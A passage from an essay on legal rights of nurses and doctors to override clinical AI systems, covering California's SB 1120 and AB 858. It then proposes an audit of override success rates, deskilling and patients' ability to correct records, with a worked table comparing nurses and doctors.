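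Laws that give nurses or doctors a general right to override AI are harder to find. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers a related problem in health insurance. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny treatment as medically unnecessary, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. A reviewer who merely signed the software's denial would break this rule, though outsiders might struggle to prove it. The law helps treating doctors get insurers to consider their views, but it doesn't protect a nurse whose hospital tells her to follow an alert.

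Another California bill, AB 858, would have covered that nurse. Introduced in 2021, it would have let hospital workers who provide direct care override health software and clinical guidelines if they judged this best for the patient and it was within their scope of practice. It did not become law. National Nurses United's published AI principles include a right to exercise professional judgement, but a union's principles bind an employer only if they become part of a contract. A useful contract clause would have to specify who may override which systems, protect people who do so in good faith from discipline, and require a reply to their reasons rather than just a signature from somebody else.

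### A short audit

A hospital or agency could check much of this itself with existing measures. It could compare how often different groups' overrides succeed, test over time how staff perform without the system, and find out whether the people affected by decisions can get a hearing.

Comparing overrides fairly requires knowing what people thought before they saw the system's output, including any objections they never raised. Suppose a hospital records these first judgements for a random sample of cases. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this took doctors only about a minute longer per case. The hospital finds 100 disagreements with the system among its nurses and 100 among its doctors, and later establishes who was right.

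| | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the system | 100 | 100 |
| Were right to disagree | 40 | 40 |
| Were right and raised an objection | 24 | 38 |
| Were right and had the objection accepted | 12 | 36 |

The hospital accepted half of the nurses' correct objections and 95% of the doctors'. The nurses also kept quiet in 16 of the 40 cases where they were right, so their judgement prevailed in only 30% of those cases, compared with 90% for the doctors. A difference this large would need an explanation, though there might be an acceptable one. For example, the nurses' correct objections may have come in emergencies when nobody had time to listen. The hospital should avoid using these records to rank individual nurses, who might then start writing down whatever they expect the system to say.

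To measure changes in skill, the hospital would test staff on cases with known answers before introducing the system and at regular intervals afterwards, always with the system off. As in a good study of deskilling, it would also need to retest staff after a few days of unaided work and compare them with similar staff who don't use the system.

The auditor would count how many decision subjects knew that a system was involved, how many could see the data about them, and how often their account changed the data or the decision. Karnatak and colleagues argue that explanations and citations are not enough unless the user can also question and correct the output. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that participation means little if nobody takes up what people say, so counting complaint forms would not be enough.

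An auditor could also test the process directly by creating a dummy record with a known error, such as a pet's prescription under its owner's name, and asking a volunteer to get it corrected. The auditor would note how many people the volunteer had to persuade, how long the correction took, and whether it reached the pharmacist's screen as well as the doctor's.
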